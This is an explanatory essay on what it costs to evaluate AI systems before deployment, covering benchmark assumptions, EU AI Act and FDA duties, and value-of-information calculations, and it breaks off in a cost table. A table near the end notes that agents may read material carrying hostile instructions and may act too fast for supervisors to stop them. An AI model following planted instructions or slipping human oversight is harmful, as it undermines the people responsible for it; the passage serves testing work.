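# What It Costs to Evaluate AI Systems in Regulated Settings, and Whether Testing Assumptions Pays Off

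## What evaluation rules require, and what every evaluation assumes

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system before anyone sells or uses it, to estimate how well and how safely it will work. Regulators in medicine, finance and several other fields require such testing or are considering it. Testing takes money and time, and its results apply to real use only if certain assumptions hold, for instance about who will type the questions and what they will do with the answers. Testers often leave these assumptions unstated.

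A vendor might tell a hospital that its chatbot for patients' questions about symptoms names the right condition in 95% of written test cases. That score comes from a real trial, reanalysed in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), in which accuracy fell to 34% when ordinary people asked the questions. Could the hospital have predicted this drop from the test alone?

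Looking at how the testers built the test could have revealed at least part of this. Three physicians wrote the cases and four others reviewed them. The seven had an average of 24 years' experience. Each case contained everything needed to answer it. The model received a single message and gave a single answer, which the testers scored as if it were the final decision. Patients, by contrast, leave out the symptom that matters, come back with a second question, and sometimes ignore the advice.

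A written test of this sort is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluation-deployment gap is the difference between a system's score in testing and its performance in real use. An assumption here is a condition that evaluators take for granted and that must hold for the score to carry over to real use. The 95% score accurately measured how the models handle complete cases written by doctors, but that is not what the hospital wants to know.

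### Task and outcome assumptions

Raman and colleagues sort assumptions by the data needed to test them. A task assumption concerns the inputs and interactions the system will meet, so samples of these are enough to test it. The chatbot benchmark assumes that physicians' questions resemble patients' questions, which the hospital can check by comparing them with a sample of patients' messages. An outcome assumption concerns what people do with the output and what happens as a result. The benchmark assumes that the patient acts on the chatbot's answer. Transcripts can't test that, because the patient decides after the conversation has ended, so the hospital would need an experiment or records of what patients went on to do.

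More formally, the prompt-response pairs that the benchmark produces have a probability distribution, and so do the pairs that real use produces. A task assumption can be checked with a statistical test of whether the two distributions are equal. An outcome assumption involves facts that appear in neither distribution. The table applies this distinction to four assumptions that Raman and colleagues draw from published health studies.

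| What the evaluation takes for granted | Kind | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions resemble patients' questions | Task | A sample of questions from real users |
| One complete message resembles a back-and-forth conversation | Task | Conversations with several turns |
| The user's decision matches the system's answer | Outcome | An experiment in which users make the decisions |
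| A stand-in measure, such as health workers' opinion of the advice, tracks patients' health | Outcome | Published evidence linking the two, or a new randomised trial |

The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions lie along a spectrum, that some need both kinds of data, and that some outcomes are hard to test even with outcome data. Passing a test also doesn't prove that an assumption holds. Patients' messages may match the benchmark in length and vocabulary but differ in a way nobody thought to compare, and a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the sample was too small to show one.

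Not every false assumption matters much, and sensitivity analysis is a way of finding out which ones do: change an assumption and measure how far the result moves. For the chatbot, this means running the same cases in patients' wording instead of doctors' wording and recording the change in accuracy, then moving from single messages to whole conversations and recording it again. If B is the error rate on the benchmark and D is the error rate in use, the idea is that

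D − B ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

where each Γ is the part of the gap that belongs to one assumption. The sum is only approximate because the order of the changes affects the shares. Patients' wording might do little harm in a single message and a lot in a long conversation. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the result as a rough ranking of what to test first. There is a further weakness in how they apply the method: they assign to outcome assumptions whatever part of the gap remains after the task assumptions, so that part also absorbs anything they didn't think to vary.

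### What makes up the burden

Each of these checks adds to the evaluation burden, meaning the money, staff time, computing, delay and intrusion that an evaluation imposes. The five overlap, since staff time also costs money, but a single total in dollars would leave out a lot. If a nurse spends an hour labelling test conversations, for example, the total would include the nurse's pay but not the lost time with patients.

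The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked companies and civil society how the government should hold AI systems to account. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) lists five cost drivers supplied by the AI company Hugging Face: technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, expertise in the social setting where the system will run, data creation and labelling, and computing. Three of the five are specialist knowledge and a fourth is largely labour, so computing may well be the smaller part of the cost for many evaluations.

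Delay and intrusion are harder to measure in money. Some delay is deliberate. NTIA cites a proposal for a legal minimum period for evaluating the most capable models before release, with guaranteed time for outside researchers. Evaluation is intrusive because evaluators often need material that the developer or the user would rather keep private. One suggested remedy is technical tools that let auditors run specific queries on a dataset without receiving the data. Testing assumptions about outcomes adds further intrusion, because someone has to observe what patients or borrowers actually do.

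### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk by themselves. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) adds the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness. Under Annex I, AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, is also high-risk if the AI serves a safety function and the product needs an outside check. A chatbot that its maker intends for diagnosis would probably be high-risk under Annex I.

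*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the provider, roughly the company that develops and sells the system, to test it and manage its risks. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, revise the estimates as data arrive after sale, and reduce the risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose.

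The article sets no thresholds of its own. It requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of the organisation using the system, and the likely context of use, which comes close to a duty to think about assumptions. But testing in real-world conditions is optional, so a provider could comply with this article by reasoning about its users without observing any.

*Article 15* in the Commission's text also requires providers to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The hospital would therefore receive a number and learn how the provider arrived at it, but it still wouldn't know whether that number holds for its own patients.

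Then there is the paperwork, which matters a great deal for cost. The provider must write technical documentation and maintain a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and correction. Before sale it goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. How demanding this is varies a lot by use:

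- For every Annex III use except biometrics, *Article 43* in the Commission's text prescribes "internal control". The provider checks its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. No outside body has to see a credit-scoring system's test results before sale.
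- Biometric systems may use internal control only if the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have designated for the job, examines the quality management system and the documentation.
- For AI in regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product's own law already demands.

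A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning after sale can avoid one if the provider specified the changes at the outset. For software that developers update every few weeks, that exception could affect the total cost more than the first assessment does.

As of December 2026, these high-risk requirements do not yet apply to anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the timetable in Article 113 of the Act so that they apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Legislators abandoned the original date for the standalone uses, 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply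 by 2 August 2028.

Some systems will be exempt even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended Act also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already protect people equally well, so that it can limit the duplicate AI requirements. A maker of medical AI therefore cannot yet know exactly which duties it will owe, and any current estimate of their cost is a forecast.

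### The most advanced general-purpose models

A different evaluation duty already applies to the general-purpose AI models underlying many of these products. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own systems. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause harm across the whole EU market or society, *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Until a harmonised European standard exists, the provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies.

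These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. They differ from the high-risk rules because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose on which to base the metric. Its provider doesn't know which hospitals will use the model or how, so it cannot sample the questions of a particular hospital's patients. An evaluation under Article 55 might be an excellent evaluation of the model and still leave every assumption about the chatbot's patients untested.

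### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on its intended use. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a tool that transcribes clinical notes, which the FDA would likely not regulate. If the same software suggested diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress has also excluded administrative software, general wellness software, electronic patient records and some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The exclusion for decision support covers recommendations to professionals who can review the basis for them, so a chatbot that advises patients directly would not seem to qualify.

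Most AI devices are classed as moderate-risk and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale in intended use, technology and performance testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the manufacturer does not have to run a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows them forward. Other routes require more evidence. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route, which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

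Manufacturers have not always submitted clinical performance studies. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found reports of such studies for half of the authorised devices, and explicit statements that none had been done for a quarter of them. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2% were randomised trials. A retrospective study on stored scans can test a task assumption, such as that the software reads images from several hospitals' scanners equally well, but it can't show what a radiologist does after seeing the software's reading.

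By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and according to the Congressional Research Service, apparently none of them used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. It would therefore be hard to find a similar authorised device to which the hospital's chatbot could be shown equivalent. Updates are also a problem, because a changed device often needs a new submission. Since 2022 the law has let manufacturers include in their original submission a plan for specified future changes and the methods they will use to assess them.

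Under each of these regimes, a provider pays for much more than testing, so it is easy to confuse what evaluation costs in total with whether testing an assumption is worth its share of that cost. The total includes documentation, quality systems, outside assessors and delay. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the price of one more check and the chance that its result would change somebody's decision. A provider could spend heavily on compliance and still skip the inexpensive test from which the hospital would have learned that its patients don't write like physicians.

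## Theory: the objection that assumption testing costs too much, and when a test is worth its price

The hospital can run that inexpensive test only if somebody notices that the benchmark assumes physicians' wording. Raman and colleagues propose making this routine with the BenchmarkCard, a short form on which a benchmark's designers record its assumptions, and staged evaluation, which starts with cheap tests and moves to costlier ones only where doubt remains. The obvious objection is that both take too much work.

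### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

The card lists factual questions about what the benchmark is for, who wrote the examples, and whether each example contains everything needed to answer it. It also covers whether the system gets one message or a whole conversation, whether the score treats the system's answer as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. The designers answer once, from what they know about their work, so they don't have to predict who will use the benchmark. Anyone who wants to deploy a system then records whether each answer holds in their own setting. For the symptom chatbot, Raman and colleagues enter "no" four times and "partially" once. They get the same tally for a quite different case, a system that guides clinicians in ordering tests, with medical licensing exams as the evidence.

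A deployer with several benchmarks can rely most on the closest match. If none is close, the deployer at least learns that before launch.

Staged evaluation starts from the card and has five steps:

1. Compare the card with the planned use and list the differences.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real users' messages.
3. Test the task assumptions by measuring how far performance falls, and improve the system where it falls a lot.
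4. Rank the outcome assumptions by expert judgement, and set aside those that published studies already settle.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important of the rest. If an assumption fails, change the system, the evaluation or the setting.

Changing the setting can be the cheapest of these. If the benchmark assumes that patients follow the chatbot's advice and they don't, the hospital might send reminders until they mostly do.

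Testing in this order saves money when an early result makes a later study pointless. If the chatbot can't cope with patients' wording, there is no reason to pay for a trial that measures whether patients follow its advice. But the procedure has no fixed stopping point. Deployers decide when a drop in performance is small enough to move on, and after a failed test they may improve the system and test it again, so two hospitals could follow the same five steps and spend very different amounts.

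Raman and colleagues call the cards "proposed but not validated". *BenchmarkCards*, by Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024), offers some evidence for an earlier, different scheme of the same name, which records a benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations. After user studies with benchmark creators and users, they concluded that such cards can make it easier to choose a benchmark. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the cards help people predict how a system will work on a ward.

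### The objections and how well the replies hold up

Raman and colleagues answer five objections to their proposal. Two have little to do with cost: that benchmarks have worked well in machine learning for decades, and that better models will eventually make assumption testing unnecessary. The other three directly concern whether the testing is worth the effort.

The bluntest objection is that testing assumptions costs too much in practice. Raman and colleagues reply that task assumptions need "only a few samples" from the place of use, and that experts can reason about the assumptions nobody can test. The cost is therefore limited, and most of it comes at the start. The researchers add that testing can save money later, because a simpler evaluation is enough if the assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail, the evaluator knows which more expensive evaluation to use.

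They argue for these claims but don't demonstrate any of them. They don't calculate how many samples count as "a few", which depends on how small a drop the evaluator wants to detect. Their reply also leaves out the expensive part of their procedure, since step five can require a randomised trial. Reasoning from expert knowledge is cheap, but it is roughly what evaluators already do when they take for granted that patients will follow advice.

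The claim that the cost comes at the start has some support. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover after deployment if nobody collected it from the beginning. That is a good reason to spend early, but it doesn't mean the spending then stops.

Evaluation would be a one-time cost only if its results stayed true, and in at least one deployed system they went out of date quickly. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that holds live job interviews by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability shifted even between the updates the firm logged, perhaps because a supplier had altered the underlying model or because different people were applying. At the estimated rate of drift, after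 about five weeks the uncertainty about the agent's current reliability was as large as the biggest change observed around any update. This estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden shifts in a single system, but the firm would have to keep paying for evaluation even if the true figure were five months.

Zhang and Esposito also derive how often to repeat an evaluation. When sampling error is small compared with the drift, the best interval in weeks is approximately

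h = √(2c / κq)

where c is the cost of one round of evaluation, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ is the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the firm's estimate of reliability. Because of the square root, a round that costs four times as much should happen half as often. The total spent on evaluation then doubles.

A further objection is that stating assumptions adds burden with little regulatory benefit. Raman and colleagues reply that the cards would help regulators decide who is liable, because they set out when a benchmark is valid. They also compare staged evaluation with clinical trials, where regulators sometimes accept a stand-in measure if the real outcome would take too long to observe. They add that evaluators can leave some assumptions unsettled, as long as those don't create a large gap. The comparison with trials is reasonable, but it is only an analogy,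 and they cite no regulator that has used such a card. Their last point is also somewhat circular, because an evaluator who hasn't tested an assumption often has no good way of knowing that it doesn't matter.

The third objection is that the cards state the obvious, since any doctor knows that patients write differently from physicians. Raman and colleagues answer that people from very different fields and walks of life now use the same model for different purposes, so they can't be expected to share the same background knowledge. They also argue that knowing an assumption is false doesn't tell anyone how much it matters. The chatbot trial supports this last point. Moving from single messages to conversations reduced accuracy more than switching to patients' wording did, and few people would have confidently guessed which change mattered more. However, this is only one trial, and the share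 of the loss attributed to each change could differ if the analysis took them in the other order.

### What a test result is worth

Whether assumption testing is too expensive depends on whether it changes decisions, as well as on how much it costs. A €100,000 test is worth the money if it prevents a €10m mistake, but not if everyone would have done the same thing without it.

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a method for judging whether a test is worth its price. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published 1961) set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for ordinary sampling problems. The method's central quantity is the value of information, the expected gain from being able to change a decision after seeing a test result. Health economists use it to decide whether a treatment needs more research. *Value of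 Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that when a health system has a fixed budget, choosing the wrong treatment harms someone's health, so evidence that prevents wrong choices has a value that analysts can calculate.

Let a be an action, such as deploying or not deploying, let θ be the unknown truth, and let U(a, θ) be the result of taking that action when that is the truth. Without further evidence, the best anyone can do is to choose the action with the highest average result:

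V₀ = maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

With perfect information, the decision-maker learns θ before choosing. The expected value of perfect information is the improvement this brings on average:

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − V₀

Real tests are imperfect. They yield a result x that makes some truths more likely and others less likely, and the decision-maker then chooses the best action given x. The expected value of sample information is

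EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | x]] − V₀

Before subtracting the cost of the test, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result. It also can't exceed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). This makes EVPI a convenient first check, because a test that costs more than EVPI isn't worth running, however well it is designed.

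Suppose the same action a* is best after every possible result. Then the first term of EVSI is the average of E[U(a*, θ) | x] over all results, which equals E[U(a*, θ)] and is no greater than V₀. The test therefore has no value, however accurate it is. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971): "Information is of value only if it can affect action."

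Several papers on AI reach the same result. Zhang and Esposito prove that if a firm monitoring a deployed agent can't repair what it finds, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no benefit and the firm loses what it spends on it. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) finds that more precise measurement matters only if it changes a deployment that is valuable enough. In one of its calculations, the missing information about model quality is worth about $35,000. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) applies the rule to "shadow runs", in which a system makes decisions that nobody carries out. A shadow run reveals errors but not benefits, so it may be worth paying for as evidence of risk but is worth nothing as evidence of benefit. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether patients act on the chatbot's advice should pay nothing for more transcripts,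 because transcripts don't show what patients do afterward.

A vendor that has already promised a launch date and tests only to complete its file is paying for information that won't change what it does. The hospital might still use the result, so a test's value depends on who sees the result and what they are free to do.

The closest existing application to assumption testing is in clinical risk prediction. Doctors often use a risk score in populations other than the one it came from, and each time they assume that it still works. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, calculate what it is worth to check. The doctors can treat nobody, treat everybody, or treat those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold z. The net benefit of using the score is

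true positives − false positives × z / (1 − z)

with both counted as shares of the population. With a threshold of 10%, one patient rightly treated outweighs up to nine treated unnecessarily. To value a study of a given size, the method draws a plausible truth from what doctors currently know, simulates the study, finds which option they would then choose, and records how good that option is under the drawn truth. The average over many repetitions, minus the value of deciding now, is the EVSI.

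Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that if the options cost about the same to implement, doctors should choose the one with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain it is, and that uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to do more research. But their calculation covers only the uncertainty due to a finite sample. It assumes that the sample represents the target population, which is itself a task assumption.

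### A worked example

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to deploy a system, and the outcome depends on one assumption, say that users describe their problems about as fully as the benchmark does. The firm thinks this holds with probability 0.7. If it deploys the system, it gains €2m if the assumption holds and loses €1m if it fails. If it doesn't deploy, it neither gains nor loses anything.

Deploying without a test is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = €1.1m on average, so the firm would deploy if it could not test. With perfect information, it would deploy only when the assumption holds, which is worth 0.7 × 2 = €1.4m on average. Perfect information therefore adds €0.3m, which is the 30% chance of being wrong multiplied by the €1m loss. The firm should pay no more than this for any test.

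An actual test gives a pass in 90% of cases where the assumption holds and a fail in 80% of cases where it doesn't. There are four possibilities:

| Test result | Assumption | Probability | Gain if deployed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Holds | 0.63 | €2m | +€1.26m |
| Pass | Fails | 0.06 | −€1m | −€0.06m |
| Fail | Holds | 0.07 | €2m | +€0.14m |
| Fail | Fails | 0.24 | −€1m | −€0.24m |

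After a pass, the firm deploys, which contributes €1.2m. After a fail, deployment would contribute €0.14m − €0.24m = −€0.1m, so the firm does not deploy. Testing therefore adds €0.1m, raising the value of the firm's strategy from €1.1m to €1.2m. The test is worth buying at €50,000 but not at €150,000, even though €150,000 is only half of what perfect information would be worth.

The imperfect test is worth €0.2m less than perfect information. Of this gap, €0.06m comes from bad deployments that the test misses and €0.14m from good ones that the firm wrongly abandons. A firm looking for a better test in this situation should worry more about false alarms than missed failures, which is probably the opposite of most people's instinct about safety testing.

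The result also depends heavily on how confident the firm was before the test that the assumption holds. If the firm put the probability at 0.8 or higher, the same test is worth nothing, because the firm would rationally deploy even after a fail. Below 0.1, the test is also worth nothing, because even a pass wouldn't persuade the firm to deploy. The test is worth most, about €0.47m, when the probability is one third and the firm is exactly undecided. The objection about stating the obvious is therefore partly right, because nobody should pay to check an assumption when everyone justifiably knows whether it holds.

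Ranking assumptions by sensitivity analysis, as Raman and colleagues suggest, accounts only for how far each one moves the result. The priority for testing also depends on how likely the assumption is to fail and whether anyone would then act differently. Health economists combine all three in the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the most that learning one unknown could be worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that this measure answers a slightly different question from sensitivity analysis that varies one input at a time. For example, accuracy may change a lot because patients hold conversations instead of sending one complete message. The hospital already knows that they do, so it should spend its money on finding out how much accuracy falls.

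So far the firm can only deploy or walk away. Suppose it can also repair the system for €1m, after which the system earns the full €2m regardless of what users write. Without a test, repairing is worth €1m, slightly less than deploying the system unrepaired, so the firm would deploy without repairing. With a test, it deploys after a pass and repairs after a fail, which is worth 1.2 + 0.31 × 1 = €1.51m. The test is now worth €0.41m, about four times as much as when the firm couldn't repair. Zhang and Esposito conclude from their own model that firms can't judge an evaluation budget separately from a repair budget, and this example shows why. A regulator who wants firms to value testing might do well to make repairs easier, for instance by allowing planned updates without a new approval.

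All of these numbers depend on the 0.7, and somebody has to choose it. Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe one method, in which an expert gives a best estimate and the sample size it feels equivalent to. A best estimate of 30% that feels equivalent to data from ten patients becomes a probability distribution, Beta(3, 7), which later data can update. The method is sensible, but its starting point is still a guess, often made by someone who wants to deploy the system. A developer who sincerely believes the value is 0.85 instead of 0.7 will do the arithmetic correctly and conclude that the test is worthless.

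### When outsiders bear part of the loss

The firm's calculation also leaves out harm to others. Suppose that if the assumption fails, outsiders lose a further €4m, for example because patients who should have gone to hospital stayed at home. The total loss is then €5m.

| | To the firm | To society |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying untested | €1.1m | −€0.1m |
| Best choice without a test | Deploy: €1.1m | Don't deploy: €0 |
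| Deploying only after a pass | €1.2m | €0.96m |
| Value of the test | €0.1m | €0.96m |

The tested strategy is worth 1.26 − 0.06 × 5 = €0.96m to society, compared with nothing for the best untested choice, which is to keep the system off the market. The test is still worth €0.1m to the firm, so the firm won't buy one that costs €150,000, even though it is well worth buying for society. Without a requirement, the firm deploys the system untested, which costs society €0.1m on average. The economic case for requiring the test is that society ends up €1.06m better off, before the price of the test.

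If the firm had to pay outsiders the €4m, its calculation would match society's and it would buy the test voluntarily. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines when making the firm pay for harm works. In its model, a developer can release a product to everyone or first to a limited number of users, whose experience may reveal how harmful the product is. Let b be the benefit to a user after subtracting the harm the user expects to suffer personally, N the size of the population, and s the expected harm to each person if everyone uses the product, divided by N. Let χ, which is either 0 or 1, represent the developer's small share in the harm. If the developer agrees with society about the risk, it releases to everyone immediately when χs ≤ b. Society would want this only when (N + χ)s ≤ b. Since N is large, the developer would skip a trial that society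 wants for a wide range of risks.

Charging developers for harm afterwards solves this if developers and regulators agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases anyway. Charging in advance could correct for optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer really believed, and developers would have an incentive to feign pessimism to lower the charge. Limited liability also weakens charges for harm, because a company can't pay more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues find that running a limited trial and basing approval on its results achieves the best outcome without the regulator having to know anyone's beliefs. Their best policy requires no trial when uncertainty is low.

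In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator limits the number of people in the trial because the developer would otherwise expose too many. The drawback of testing in the model is the harm done during the trial, which the developer mostly doesn't bear. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out fixed costs such as fees and paperwork, and they acknowledge that including them would mean that some products are neither tested nor released. Critics of regulation worry about those losses, so the model doesn't answer their objection. It also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which favours the regulator if the developer happens to be right.

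The requirement for approval can matter more than the requirement to test. Suppose the test in the worked example gives a pass in only 80% of cases where the assumption holds. After a fail, deployment would be worth 0.28 − 0.24 = €0.04m to the firm, so the firm would deploy whatever the result. The test would then be worth nothing to the firm, but it would still be worth €0.82m to society if someone could stop the launch after a fail. A rule that required only testing would gain society nothing here, because the firm would run the test, file the report and launch.

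Hirshleifer showed that private incentives can also produce too much information. In his example, people own claims to future corn, and one person secretly learns which of two possible harvests will occur. That person can make a large profit by selling the claims that are about to become worthless. If everyone learned it, prices would change but there would be no more corn, so the community would gain nothing. Similarly, a vendor might pay a lot for a top benchmark score that wins customers from an equally good rival without making patients any better off. Hirshleifer's result changes when people can use public information to produce something more valuable. For AI testing, the equivalent would be a hospital choosing a system that is safer for its own patients.

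### Delay and shared results

The delay caused by a test can lose a firm more money than the test itself costs. Suppose the system in the worked example would be in use for 24 months before a successor replaces it, with gains and losses building up evenly, and the test delays the launch by two months. The tested strategy then loses a twelfth of its value, falling from €1.2m to €1.1m. The firm gets the same amount without testing, so even a free test would not be worth running for the firm. With a one-month delay, the test is worth €50,000, which is also its price, so the firm only breaks even. A two-month delay reduces society's gain from the test by a much smaller proportion, from €0.96m to €0.88m.

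The firm could avoid the wait by deploying the system while it runs the test. Then the test is worth about €92,000 to the firm, nearly the full amount, and society ends up only about €8,000 worse off than if the firm had waited. But this works only if the firm can withdraw the system and the harm then stops. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, if a release can't be reversed, learning from it has no value, and the regulator must decide whether to allow it using only the evidence available beforehand.

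Sharing a test, by contrast, makes it more worthwhile, because one test can inform many decisions. If ten hospitals each face the decision in the worked example, and the assumption holds either for all of them or for none, a single test is worth €100,000 to each and €1m in total. No hospital would buy the €150,000 test alone, but it is worth €200,000 to two hospitals that share it. Health economists routinely add up the value of information in this way. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, an analysis of treatments for pituitary tumours, multiplies the value of perfect information per patient by the number of patients over the lifetime of the treatments.

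*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) estimates the value of further validating a model that predicts the risk of death after a heart attack, with a treatment threshold of 2%. The available evidence already favoured using the model. Scaled to all heart attacks in the United States, the loss from the remaining uncertainty was still equivalent to 400 missed true positives or 19,600 extra false positives a year, though no single hospital would have noticed its share.

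Each hospital would prefer that another one pay for the test. Hirshleifer describes the traditional version of this problem, in which inventors invest too little because they can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Raman and colleagues suggest a public database of trials and tested assumptions, similar to existing clinical trial registries. The database would make results easier to find but wouldn't make anyone pay for the first test, so a requirement or a public grant would probably still be necessary.

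Some results also don't carry over from one setting to another. Srivastava gives an invented example of an AI system that issues refunds, in which 1% of refunds are unsafe and each unsafe one costs $200. The company is willing to lose $300,000 a year. In a pilot with 300 cases a day, expected losses are $219,000 a year even without human checks, so the system passes easily. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, losses without checks would reach $1.2m. Reviewers would have to catch about 75% of the unsafe refunds to stay within the limit, but the same team would catch only about 31%, because it can review only 600 cases a day. Although the example is invented, the problem is an ordinary one. The pilot result depended on staff being able to keep up, which they could do at the pilot's volume but not at the planned one. A hospital that borrows a result from a smaller hospital should check whether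 its own staff can keep up with its caseload.

### Assumptions that no affordable sample can settle

In the worked example, a better test moves the firm closer to the value of perfect information, and a larger sample usually makes a better test. This may not hold for agentic AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and often keep a memory of earlier work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agentic systems strain.

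| What ordinary testing assumes | Why agentic systems strain it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Behaviour is a path through many steps, and similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent finds its own material while running, and some of it may contain hostile instructions |
| The connected tools and services are fixed before deployment | Agents can gain new tools and helper agents later |
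| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference carries forward and can change the outcome |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent breaks its goal into parts and may reorder them |
| The behaviour of tested parts predicts the behaviour of the whole | Several agents together can behave in ways that none does alone |
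| A human supervisor can understand the system and stop it in time | Agents are opaque, delegate to one another and act quickly |

One scenario shows the problem with grouping actions into classes and testing only one from each. A planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit to a different support area. It also proposes to reassign the unit protecting the main force an hour before the attack. A standard method would treat both moves as "reassign a unit" and test only one. If it tested the maintenance unit's move, the test would reveal nothing about the dangerous one.

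Independence has the most direct effect on sample size. The average of independent runs keeps getting more precise as testers add runs. But if every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.1, the average can never be more precise than that of ten independent runs, however many runs testers add. Testers who overlook this correlation will also overstate their confidence, because the usual formulas assume the runs are independent. In the worked example, perfect information would still have the same value, but the available test may provide little of that value, however much is spent on it.

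Richard and colleagues inferred these strains from the properties of agents and the logic of the methods, rather than measuring them. They relied on public documents, so military testers may have solved some of the problems without disclosing it. They are also less pessimistic than the table suggests, and think testers can still support narrower claims, for instance about a tightly limited mission or about how much results vary between runs. Some of the remaining evidence can come only from watching the system in service, so somebody has to keep revisiting the decision to deploy. Where no method can supply the evidence, they recommend that an approval expire under conditions defined in advance, and that a named person be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

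## Forecasts: what governments and critics predicted that AI rules would cost

The worked example assumed a price for the test, €50,000 or €150,000. A government drafting a rule has to guess what thousands of firms will spend on products that mostly don't exist yet. It usually does this in an impact assessment, an official estimate of what a proposed law will cost and achieve. For the EU AI Act, critics and supporters started from the same estimate of the cost per system, but their totals differed by a factor of more than ten.

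### From minutes of work to billions of euros

The European Commission paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the costs. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) split each planned requirement into activities such as checking data or holding a meeting. They took the time an employee needs for each activity from standard tables that the German government uses, multiplied it by a wage of €32 an hour, and added purchases and extra staff.

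| Requirement | Staff time (rounded) | Purchases and extra staff | Cost for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours | €0 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 hours | €3,200 | €4,390 |
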